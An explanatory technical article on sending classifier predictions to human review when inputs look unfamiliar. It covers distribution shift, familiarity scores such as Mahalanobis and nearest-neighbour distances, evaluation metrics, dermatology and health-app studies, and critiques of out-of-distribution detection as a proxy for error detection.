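# Deferring classifier decisions to human review when inputs look unfamiliar

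## Deferral, familiarity scores and distribution shift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a diagnosis to a photograph of a skin lesion, or label a loan application "will repay" or "will default". It learns to do this from training data, a collection of past inputs with known answers. Deferral means passing a case to a reviewer, usually a human expert and sometimes a stronger model, instead of acting on the classifier's output. Systems often defer a case because the input is unfamiliar. A second program, the detector, gives each new input a familiarity score, which measures how close it is to the training data, and cases with low scores go to the reviewer.

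This practice draws on two lines of research. Selective classification, which goes back to work by C. K. Chow in the 1950s, studies classifiers that may decline to answer. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) give the example of a diagnostic system that refers patients it tends to misdiagnose to doctors and handles the rest. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a newer field, aims to spot inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs. Many deferral scores were first developed for OOD detection. Heng and Soh (2025) point out in *Know When to Abstain* that using them for deferral assumes the classifier is more likely to be wrong on inputs far from its training data.

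### One case through the system

Suppose a clinic photographs a mole and sends the image to a neural network that chooses among eight diagnoses. The network first turns the pixels into features, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers computed in its next-to-last layer. The final layer converts the features into one raw value per diagnosis, and a step called softmax rescales these values so that they are positive and sum to one. The diagnosis with the largest value becomes the prediction, say melanoma at 0.91. The network produces these eight values for any image, even an unrelated one such as a photograph of a carpet.

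The detector takes the same features and computes a familiarity score $s(x)$, either from their distance to the features of training images or from an estimate of how densely training images fill that region. A threshold $\gamma$ then settles who handles the case:

$$
\text{decision}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the classifier's prediction} & \text{if } s(x)\ge\gamma\\ \text{defer to the reviewer} & \text{if } s(x)<\gamma\end{cases}
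$$

The clinic chooses $\gamma$ in advance using a calibration set of in-distribution cases held out from training. If that set has 1,000 images and the clinic places $\gamma$ just above the 50 lowest scores, about 5% of ordinary cases will go to review. If the mole scores below $\gamma$, a dermatologist reviews the image and her diagnosis is used, regardless of the classifier's 0.91 output.

Selective classification and OOD detection, which Liang and colleagues compare, use the same rule but set the threshold $\gamma$ for different purposes. In selective classification, the operator tunes $\gamma$ to a target share of cases kept or to a target error rate, which requires calibration cases with known answers. In OOD detection, the operator typically tunes it so that a chosen share of in-distribution cases passes, which requires no known answers. A clinic can therefore set up a familiarity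 detector without checking where its classifier makes mistakes.

### Three kinds of shift

A classifier receives an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. Distribution shift can change $P(x)$ (how often each kind of input occurs), $P(y\mid x)$ (the rule that links input to label), or both.

Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. A new X-ray machine is a typical medical cause. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that reads chest X-rays. A statistical test immediately detected a sudden switch to another manufacturer's equipment (P < .001, against .41 without a switch). The model's performance also fell, although the correct reading of a given X-ray does not depend on who built the machine. In lending, *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) followed monthly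 credit records of Brazilian consumers from August 2019. People's use of loans and credit cards drifted from the start, as holidays, interest rates and inflation changed their habits.

Under semantic shift, some inputs belong to none of the classifier's classes, so any class it assigns them is wrong. In the ISIC 2019 skin-lesion benchmark, for example, 2,047 of the 8,238 test images belong to an "unknown" category that never occurs among the 25,331 training images, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. The best algorithm in that challenge reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its per-class accuracies) of 82.0% on familiar data and 58.8% on data meant to reflect clinical variety, and *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* identifies the diagnoses missing from training as particularly hard. Lending offers fewer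 natural cases, because almost every loan is either "repaid" or "defaulted". A hypothetical case is a fraud filter with the labels "genuine applicant" and "stolen identity" that begins to receive criminals' applications in the names of people who do not exist.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, even if the inputs look the same. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment* gives a medical example in which certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray that doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 may since then mean COVID-19 pneumonia. For lending, *DriftSurf* (2020) describes borrowers whom lockdown left temporarily without work and with more debt. A model from before the pandemic would rate them as bad risks, though the old link between those features and default no longer held. In the lending example, both the inputs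 and their link to default changed, which is probably the usual situation.

Polo and colleagues' method separates the two movements. It rests on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. The total shift splits exactly:

$$
\mathrm{KL}_{x,y}=\mathrm{KL}_{x}+\mathrm{KL}_{y\mid x}
$$

The first term on the right is the shift in inputs, and the second is the shift in the rule. In the Brazilian data, the total stayed close to the input shift until February 2020. The two then separated, and a larger share of the total came from changes in late payment itself. Polo and colleagues suspect this was due to the relief that banks gave their customers, such as longer payment intervals. Estimating the second term requires labels. A familiarity score uses only $x$, so it can respond to a shift in inputs but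 can't detect a shift in the rule alone.

Authors use these terms inconsistently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept/semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes, which Liang and colleagues call "label shift". Polo and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in the proportions of existing classes. The study of feeding tubes calls its change of X-ray equipment "concept drift". Understanding a claim that a detector "handles concept shift" therefore requires looking at the experiment behind it.

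### One case or a whole batch

The term "shift detection" covers two kinds of detector. One scores a single case, which deferral requires because someone must decide about each case, such as a patient's mole, as it arrives. The other compares a batch of recent cases with a reference set and tests whether the two differ statistically. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) takes the second approach, framing the monitoring of medical AI as hypothesis testing.

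Drift is much easier to detect in a batch of cases than in a single case. Suppose familiarity scores follow a bell curve, and drifted cases score on average half a standard deviation lower than ordinary ones. The two curves overlap so much that a random ordinary case outscores a random drifted case only about 64% of the time. But the average score of 64 drifted cases is four standard errors below normal, which hardly ever happens by chance.

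In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) compared tests that look for a shift across a batch of images with detectors that score images one at a time. They trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another with matching classes. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98.2% on the first collection to 84.4% on the second. Batch tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally improved as the window grew, and one detected the shift at a consistently high rate with only 16 images. Six single-image detectors ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one only 71% to 77% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

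An alarm about a batch of inputs leads to a different response from deferral, because it does not identify which patient's prediction a doctor should check. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their detection step did not use outcome labels. They found no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole, but they detected one in April 2020 using a rolling 14-day window. They then updated the model, which improved its predictions.

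The difference also affects what "out-of-distribution" (OOD) can mean. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, consider an unambiguous definition under which a set of images is OOD for a classifier if the classifier's accuracy on the set falls below a level the user chooses. This definition works only for sets, because a single image has no accuracy rate.

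### Three questions behind one threshold

Operators often rely on the single threshold $\gamma$ to settle three separate matters.

Whether a case comes from another distribution depends only on the data, so the answer is the same for any classifier with that training set. The answer can also be vague. Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step, and a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, but nobody can say at which step the photographs left the training distribution.

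Whether an input is misclassified depends on the particular classifier, and anyone with the correct labels can check. Guérin and colleagues call the inputs a classifier gets wrong out-of-model-scope. At the first step of brightening, four in five pictures were still within scope. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between an "outlier label" and a "failure label". They object that researchers say they aim to detect failures but then test their detectors on outliers.

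Whether the reviewer would do better than the classifier also depends on the reviewer, and possibly on when the review takes place. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, model reviewers whose reliability varies over time with fatigue and cognitive biases.

Under semantic shift the first two answers are the same, since a case from an unknown class is both foreign and certain to be misclassified. In other settings they can differ, as in this invented example. A clinic's classifier receives 1,000 cases, 900 from the training distribution and 100 from a new clinic that uses a different camera. The detector defers 45 of the familiar cases and 55 of the unfamiliar ones. The classifier would have been wrong on 31 of the 100 deferred cases, and it is wrong on 54 of the 900 it keeps. So the detector catches more than half of the foreign cases but only 31 of the 85 errors.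 If the reviewer makes 20 mistakes on the deferred cases, deferral prevents 11 errors on balance. If the reviewer is tired and makes 35, deferral adds four. The disputes over familiarity-based deferral are about how much these three answers differ in practice.

### Measures

The example supplies figures for most of the standard measures. The last two rows need scores for individual cases.

| Measure | Definition | Illustration |
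|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of cases the classifier decides itself | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| Selective risk | The classifier's error rate on the cases it decides itself | 54 of 900, or 6% |
| False alarm rate | Share of in-distribution cases that the detector flags | 45 of 900, or 5% |
| Miss rate | Share of the cases due for flagging that the detector lets through | 45 of the 100 foreign cases, or 45% |
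| False positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) | Share of OOD cases that pass when the threshold passes 95% of in-distribution cases | 45%, since this threshold passes 855 of 900 |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random in-distribution case scores above a random OOD case | In-distribution scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and OOD scores 0.5, 0.2: right in 5 of 6 pairs, or 0.83 |
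| AURC (area under the risk-coverage curve) | Selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage | Four cases from highest score to lowest, with only the third misclassified: risks 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, average 0.15 |

Coverage and selective risk should be reported together, because a system can reach a very low risk by deferring all but a few easy cases. The miss rate depends on which cases the detector was supposed to flag. At a single threshold, the detector misses 45% of the foreign cases and 64% of the classifier's errors (54 of 85).

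FPR95 and AUROC are used in the same two ways. The table treats in-distribution cases as the "positives", as does *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026). In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), the positives are correct predictions, so FPR95 is the share of misclassified cases that pass when 95% of the correct ones do. A detector can also do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In the aerial test by Almansour and Tonguz, the Mahalanobis distance, a widely used distance score, had the best AUROC of the six, 0.773, but its FPR95 was 0.854, which means that a threshold that treats 95% of one group correctly treats 85% of the other group wrongly.

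Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main metric because it measures errors directly and reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the order in which the score ranks the cases. Two years later, Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, found a fault in it in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). Selective risk divides by the number of cases kept, so an error near the top of the ranking counts very heavily. In the four-case illustration, a single error gives an AURC of 0.06 in last place and 0.52 in first. Traub and colleagues divide by all cases instead, which gives 0.06 and 0.25. Their version substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six data sets. A small difference in AURC between two scores is weak evidence that either is better.

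### Four views on who should decide

One view is that unfamiliar cases should go to a reviewer, because the classifier's test results apply only to inputs like those in its training data. Critics such as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, and Guérin and colleagues argue that current detectors measure the wrong thing, either because distance in a classifier's features does not show where an input came from or because detectors should target the classifier's errors directly. A third view is that a case should be deferred only when the reviewer's expected error plus the cost of review is lower than the classifier's expected error. Others focus on the threshold, which they think should come with a statistical guarantee, for instance on the error rate or the false alarm rate, that holds under assumptions stated in advance.

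## The case for sending unfamiliar inputs to a reviewer

A classifier's test accuracy is measured on cases that resemble its training data. It doesn't show how well the classifier will handle a mole photographed with an unfamiliar camera, or a disease missing from the training set. Supporters of familiarity-based deferral conclude that a reviewer should decide such cases. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) write in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that a classifier can give a meaningful answer only on inputs reasonably similar to its training samples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, arguing that a classifier should make no prediction on an input from outside its training distribution.

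Lee and colleagues also explain why unfamiliar inputs can receive high softmax confidence. The final layer divides the feature space into one region per class, and softmax returns a probability close to one for any input deep inside a region, even if no training image is near it.

The approach is also easy to adopt. A system that predicts the classifier's mistakes needs a collection of known mistakes, and a system that compares the classifier with its reviewers needs a record of the reviewers' past decisions. A hospital that buys a finished classifier may have neither. A familiarity detector needs only the features of the training inputs, or a summary of them, and a calibration set without labels. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), at the University of Washington, chose health-app detectors that work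 on an existing classifier without retraining it and without examples of unfamiliar inputs, so that regulators, auditors and app platforms could add them too. The vendor would still have to give these outsiders access to the network's internal features.

### Three familiarity scores

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, in units of the cloud's own spread in that direction. Lee and colleagues apply it to the features $f(x)$ from the network's next-to-last layer. They first average the features of the $N_c$ training inputs in each class $c$. They then compute a single covariance matrix from all $N$ training inputs, which records how widely the features scatter around their class means and how they vary together:

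$$
\hat\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i),\qquad
\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}
$$

For a new input, the detector computes the squared distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest. A minus sign turns it into a familiarity score, with higher values for more familiar inputs:

$$
s_M(x)=-\min_c\,\bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)
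$$

Suppose there are only two features and one class, with mean $(0,0)$ and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$. The standard deviations are then 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. Two new cases arrive, at $(3,0)$ and $(0,1.5)$:

$$
d^2(3,0)=\frac{3^2}{4}+\frac{0^2}{0.25}=2.25,\qquad d^2(0,1.5)=\frac{0^2}{4}+\frac{1.5^2}{0.25}=9
$$

In ordinary distance, the second case, $(0,1.5)$, is half as far from the mean as the first, $(3,0)$. But it is three standard deviations from the mean, in a direction where training cases hardly vary, while the first is only one and a half. If the features follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, the share of familiar cases whose squared distance, measured in standard deviations, exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$, which equals 5% at $t=5.99$. With that cutoff, the detector passes $(3,0)$ and defers $(0,1.5)$. The boundary is an ellipse that extends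 4.9 from the mean along the first axis and 1.2 along the second.

Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect clouds of this shape. If every class's features follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form, because the quadratic terms are equal for all classes and cancel. Other feature distributions can produce the same softmax layer, so its form doesn't prove that the features are normal. They therefore checked for normality indirectly, by assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, and this matched the softmax layer's accuracy. Sun and colleagues later ran a direct statistical test on trained features and rejected normality for each class. The score may still rank inputs usefully when the assumption fails, but a theoretical cutoff such as 5.99 is no longer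 valid.

The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. The detector rescales every feature vector to length one, measures the distance from the new input to each training input, sorts these distances and takes the $k$-th smallest:

$$
z=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert_2},\qquad s_k(x)=-r_k(z)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2
$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest training vector. With $k=3$ and smallest distances of 0.10, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.60, the score is −0.22. Setting $k$ above one prevents a single stray training image from making a strange input look familiar. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and $k=1{,}000$ for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and about a million images. Familiar images tend to produce longer feature vectors than foreign ones,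 so without the rescaling two familiar images can lie far apart. On ImageNet, the rescaling lowered FPR95, the share of foreign images that pass, by 61 percentage points.

This distance doubles as an estimate of density, since a short distance to the $k$-th neighbour means that training inputs crowd around $z$. For $n$ training inputs with $m$ features each, and a constant $c$,

$$
\hat p(z)=\frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{\,m-1}}
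$$

The exponent is $m-1$ because vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere. Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on $r_k$ reproduces the optimal decision rule for these estimated densities if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where training data are sparse. Real unfamiliar inputs may not be spread evenly, since images from a new camera, for example, would probably cluster together.

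The likelihood score estimates density outright. A developer fits a model $p_\theta$ to the training inputs, choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make those inputs as probable as possible, and scores a new input by $s_L(x)=\log p_\theta(x)$. If the model is a normal distribution over the features of each class, with the shared covariance from above, the log-density for class $c$ is

$$
\log p(f(x)\mid c)=-\tfrac12\,d_c^2(x)-\tfrac12\log\det(2\pi\hat\Sigma)
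$$

The last term is the same for every input, so the Mahalanobis score ranks inputs by their highest class density. In the two-point example, the densities are 0.052 at $(3,0)$ and 0.0018 at $(0,1.5)$, a ratio of about 29. Developers can also fit far more flexible models, such as neural networks that learn to generate images like those in the training set. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) object that such models require large changes to the training procedure and much tuning, which sacrifices some of the simplicity that makes familiarity scores appealing. Critics dispute that any of the three reliably measures familiarity.

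When Sun and colleagues ran the two distance scores on the same CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 over five sets of foreign images was 37.9% for Mahalanobis and 29.2% for nearest neighbours. Mahalanobis was much better at spotting photographs of house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) but much worse with photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%). On ImageNet the gap was wider, with averages of 87.4% and 54.7%. Sun and colleagues think this is because Mahalanobis assumes that each class forms a normally distributed cloud, which fits a thousand varied classes badly. Training the network to pull images of the same class closer together lowered the ImageNet averages to 63.2% and 38.5%. The nearest-neighbour detector did almost as well with a random 1% of the training images (39.2%), so an operator does not have to store and search the full set. Capping unusually high feature values lowered its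 FPR95 on ImageNet from 38.5% to 26.5%, but about a quarter of the foreign images still passed.

### Setting the threshold

On real features, operators usually find the threshold by ranking the scores of reference cases. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the procedure for the nearest-neighbour score. The operator chooses a false alarm rate $\alpha$, computes the $k$-th-neighbour distance for each of $n$ reference cases, sorts the distances in ascending order and takes the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold. With 2,000 cases and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 1,900th distance, and the detector flags any new case with a larger distance. The same procedure works for the other scores. The formula behind the 5.99 cutoff would give a threshold of about 566 for a network with 512 features, but that threshold would be valid only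 if the features were normally distributed.

The reference cases should come from a held-out calibration set. A network fits its training images closely, so new images from the same source tend to lie somewhat farther out, and a threshold computed on the training images would raise too many false alarms. Even with held-out cases, the chosen false-alarm rate holds only approximately for future cases unless the operator makes the assumptions that a formal bound requires. The calibration set also contains no unfamiliar cases, so the operator can't use it to learn how many the detector will miss.

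Setting the threshold requires no unfamiliar examples, but some detectors use them earlier. With a CIFAR-10 network and a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images, the plain Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues flagged 54.5% of house-number photographs, compared with 32.5% for softmax confidence. Their full method flagged 96.4%. It first alters the input slightly in the direction that raises its score, which tends to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and then combines scores from several layers of the network. Lee and colleagues tuned both steps on a validation set that included 1,000 images from the same house-number collection they later tested on.

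They also tuned without foreign images, using ordinary training images altered to fool the classifier. The share of house numbers flagged fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with a hundred classes, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. A clinic can't collect samples of diseases it hasn't foreseen, so the lower figures are a better guide to what it could expect.

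### A combined score

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, combine the two distance scores because they have different strengths. In their account, Mahalanobis works well on "far" inputs, which look nothing like the training data, and poorly on "near" ones, such as photographs of similar objects from classes that the network does not know. Their score adds a nearest-neighbour term and a normal log-density:

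$$
s(x)=-\sqrt{m}\,\log r_k(x)+\log\frac{\exp\bigl(-d_M^2(x)/2\bigr)}{\sqrt{\det(2\pi M')}},\qquad M'=M+C\cdot I
$$

Here $m$ is the number of features and $d_M$ is the Mahalanobis distance computed with $M'$. $M$ is the covariance of the whole training set, so this version uses no class labels. The constant $C$, which they set to 1, keeps directions with very little variation from dominating the distance. It can also change the ranking considerably. In the two-point example, adding 1 to both variances gives 5 and 1.25, so both points have a squared distance of 1.8. Rajasekaran and colleagues first rescale their features to equal variance, which would keep those two points in their original order.

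The two terms also use different features. The nearest-neighbour term uses the rescaled vector from the next-to-last layer, while the Mahalanobis term uses the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer. Rescaling discards the length of the feature vector, and these values recover some of that information.

The gains over nearest neighbours alone were mostly small. On ImageNet, AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.814 for near inputs and from 0.980 to 0.984 for far ones. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it rose from 0.824 to 0.859 for far inputs but fell from 0.802 to 0.788 for near ones. The gain was clearer on scanned documents, where the combined score led to 39 wrong decisions in 500 images, compared with 79 for nearest neighbours. Rajasekaran and colleagues add the terms without weights and acknowledge that a combination learned from data might do better.

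### Rare skin conditions

The argument for deferral is strongest under semantic shift, because the classifier is certain to be wrong and a reviewer who is right even occasionally will reduce errors. The operator can know this without a record of the reviewer's past decisions, but must still judge whether the reduction justifies the review. Under covariate shift, by contrast, the classifier may well be right about an unfamiliar image.

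It is easy to make a classifier mislabel unfamiliar inputs. Park and colleagues gave a skin-lesion classifier photographs of faces, and it labelled every one a vascular lesion. A lung-sound classifier classified speech, walking and laughter as crackles or wheezes.

Guha Roy and colleagues at Google tested a harder and more realistic version in dermatology. They used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants had taken up to six photographs per case with consumer cameras, and several board-certified dermatologists supplied the diagnoses. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each became the known classes. The other 199 conditions were each too rare for a classifier to learn, some with a single case, but together they made up 22% of the collection.

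Guha Roy and colleagues divided the 199 rare conditions into 68 for training, 66 for validation and 65 for testing, so that none of the rare conditions in the test set appeared in training. They also kept each patient's cases in a single group. The test set held 1,192 cases of common conditions and 937 of rare ones. A detector had to tell a rare rash from a common one in similar photographs, which is much harder than telling a face from a mole.

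Two of the methods they tested learned only from the common conditions. One used softmax confidence as the score and the other used Mahalanobis distance. The remaining methods also trained on the 68 rare conditions, in different ways. One trained the network to be undecided about them, and another gave them a single extra class called a reject bucket. Guha Roy and colleagues' own method gives each of the 68 conditions its own output class, and its score is based on their total probability:

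$$
p(\text{out}\mid x)=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{68 rare conditions}}p(c\mid x)
$$

During training, one part of the loss (the quantity that training minimises) penalises the network for predicting the wrong condition. A second part, with a tenth of the weight, penalises it for confusing common conditions with rare ones. A test case has none of the 68 conditions, but if it resembles several of them, the probabilities the network assigns to them add up.

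| Method | Trained on rare conditions? | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.681 | 90.4% | 69.1% |
| Softmax confidence | No | 0.721 | 81.3% | 69.1% |
| Softmax, trained to be undecided on rare conditions | Yes | 0.729 | 81.0% | 68.2% |
| Reject bucket | Yes | 0.756 | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| One class per rare condition, two-part loss | Yes | 0.794 | 65.9% | 74.0% |
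| Ensemble of five networks with the two-part loss | Yes | 0.830 | 61.4% | 76.3% |

The Mahalanobis distance score came last, behind the softmax confidence it was meant to improve on. Guha Roy and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data. Fitting a normal distribution over 512 features requires estimating a mean for each feature and a 512 × 512 covariance matrix, and some of the common conditions had too few cases to do this reliably. They add that public benchmarks suit the Mahalanobis score because their classes are equal in size.

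The study's own method is more than a distance score. It learns from known outliers and requires the developer to retrain the classifier, so it lacks two practical advantages that supporters claim for familiarity scores. The known outliers account for much of its success. With 17 rare conditions in training, AUROC was 0.731, barely above softmax confidence. It rose to 0.774 with 34 conditions, 0.787 with 51 and 0.794 with all 68. The study is therefore good evidence that a system can learn to recognise many of the cases its classifier is bound to get wrong, but weak evidence that it can do so using distance alone.

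The ensemble did even better on rare conditions that dermatologists had rated high-risk, meaning they could lead to permanent impairment or death if untreated. Its AUROC on these 64 cases was 0.892, compared with 0.816 for a baseline ensemble with a reject bucket. For medium-risk and low-risk cases, its AUROC was 0.814 and 0.833. The largest improvement was among patients with the darkest skin, from 0.773 to 0.943, but that group had only 28 common cases and 18 rare ones.

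Guha Roy and colleagues then asked what the errors would mean in a clinic. They assigned a cost to each outcome and had a dermatologist check the values:

| Patient's condition | Classifier names a common condition | Classifier defers |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Rare | 1 | 0 |

The ensemble cost less than the baseline at every threshold they compared, and its cost was lowest when it deferred 92% of the rare cases. The table itself makes so high a share unsurprising. Let $p$ be the chance that a case is rare and $a$ the classifier's accuracy on common conditions. Deferral is cheaper when

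$$
0.5\,(1-p)<p+(1-p)(1-a)
$$

With the ensemble's accuracy of 0.763, this holds for any $p$ above about 0.21. Rare conditions make up 44% of the test set, far above that level, but only 22% of the full collection. In an ordinary clinic, the best threshold would probably defer fewer cases. Guha Roy and colleagues say the costs are rough approximations. Setting the cost of deferring a rare case to zero assumes that the clinician who receives it diagnoses it correctly and at no expense.

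### Learning from the reviewer's answers

The reviewer's diagnoses could also supply the rare examples that helped so much in the dermatology study. With the Mahalanobis score, adding a new class takes little work. Lee and colleagues compute the mean of the new class's features and update the shared covariance, without changing the network. They began with 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and added the rest this way. This method scored 40.0% on a measure that balances old and new classes, compared with 32.7% when they retrained the softmax layer at each step.

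Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, describes a benchmark that uses images from 225 motion-triggered cameras in Serengeti National Park, where new species, behaviours and lighting conditions appear. A system receives the images in batches of ten and may request human labels for a fixed share of each batch. A test system that detected novelty and adapted to it outperformed one that ignored it for many of the kinds of novelty tested. But the gains from retraining were somewhat disappointing, and the computation required was far too great for practical use.

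### Showing familiarity to users of health apps

Some products have no specialist to review deferred cases, so the user has to decide whether to trust the result. Park and colleagues studied this situation with three published classifiers, for skin lesions, lung sounds and signs of Parkinson's disease in motion data. They expected users to supply bad inputs, such as poorly lit photographs or recordings of the wrong sound.

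The Mahalanobis detector caught nearly all inputs of the wrong kind. At a threshold that passed 95% of familiar inputs, it flagged all of the faces, 99.8% of everyday photographs and 98.0% of general sound recordings. It was much less useful for inputs of the right kind from a different source. On a second collection of skin lesion images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 74.0%, but the detector flagged only 10.1% of the images. On lung sounds recorded with a different stethoscope, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1%, and the detector flagged 45.6% of the recordings.

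Park and colleagues converted the detector's output into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100. They set a threshold that included 95% of familiar inputs. Inputs inside it scored between 90 and 100, and the rest scored between 0 and 90. They showed simulated results to 192 people recruited online, most of whom they expected to have no medical training. Each person saw 24 scenarios that varied in the type of data, the diagnosis, whether the input was familiar, and whether the app displayed the score. After each scenario, they said how much they trusted the result and whether they would make a medical decision based on it.

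As intended, participants trusted results with a high score more, and results with a low score less, than the same results without a score. The overall effect on trust was medium ($r=0.393$), and larger for familiar inputs (0.475) than for unfamiliar ones (0.317). The effect on willingness to make a medical decision was smaller (0.178). Participants also learned to some extent which inputs would score highly, more so for photographs than for graphs of motion.

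As Park and colleagues acknowledge, these were hypothetical decisions about other people's data, and a wrong choice harmed nobody. They also did not assign the scores at random, so participants who saw a low score beside a photograph of a face may have been reacting partly to the photograph. The study measured trust, but not whether people ended up with more correct diagnoses. The name "confidence score" could also easily lead users to read 95 as a 95% chance that the diagnosis is right. The lung-sound classifier was right 78.5% of the time on familiar recordings, although 95% of them would score 90 or more by design.

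Park and colleagues think the score could also help developers. If the detector rejects a properly taken photograph, the training set may have a gap. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier trained only on pale skin, whose detector might reject photographs of darker skin. Each rejection would protect a user from an untested prediction, but people with darker skin would get fewer answers from the app until the developer collected the missing images.

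## The case that unfamiliarity is the wrong thing to measure

Park and colleagues' detector flagged photographs of faces but missed most skin lesion images from a second collection, on which the classifier did much worse. Two criticisms of familiarity scores would explain this. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor, a program that rejects unsafe predictions, should detect the classifier's errors, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute. Li and colleagues argue that features learned for telling known classes apart may not show that an input is unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues would keep the existing scores but judge them by the errors they catch, whereas Li and colleagues think the scores cannot be fixed.

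Other researchers are similarly divided. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) contrast earlier work on detecting new classes with recent calls to detect failures. The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* is close to Guérin and colleagues' view, as its title suggests.

### Errors as the target

Guérin and colleagues start from a particular classifier $f$. Its scope is the set of inputs it labels correctly:

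$$
D_f=\{x : f(x)=y\}
$$

A perfect monitor would accept every input in the classifier's scope, $D_f$, and reject all others. Retraining the network changes its scope, and so changes the perfect monitor. A perfect OOD detector would accept everything from the training distribution and reject the rest, whichever classifier is in use. Guérin and colleagues think researchers adopted OOD detection as a stand-in for error detection, in the belief that what a network has learned is the same as what its training data contain.

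Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would reject some inputs that the classifier gets right, such as a slightly brightened photograph, which makes the system less useful. It would also accept familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which makes the system less safe. Under semantic shift, where unfamiliar inputs belong to classes the classifier wasn't trained on, the first problem disappears because the classifier gets all of those inputs wrong, but the second remains.

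Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters using three collections of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers), each paired with nine out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial images, altered to fool the network. They ran two networks on each of the 27 pairs, giving 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count the errors it would catch.

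For new classes, the detector's median recall (the share of the classifier's errors that it caught) was below 0.93. In most of these scenarios, it missed more than 7% of the errors even though it made no mistakes in identifying unfamiliar inputs. Recall was worse for the altered and adversarial images, where the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

The recall for new classes depends on how many foreign images the test contains. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is foreign and the classifier's error rate on familiar inputs is $e$, a perfect detector's recall is

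$$
\text{recall}=\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)\,e}
$$

With $e=5\%$, recall is 95% when half of the inputs are foreign but 51% when one in twenty is foreign. Even a perfect detector could therefore miss a much larger share of errors in a clinic that rarely sees foreign cases than in these benchmarks.

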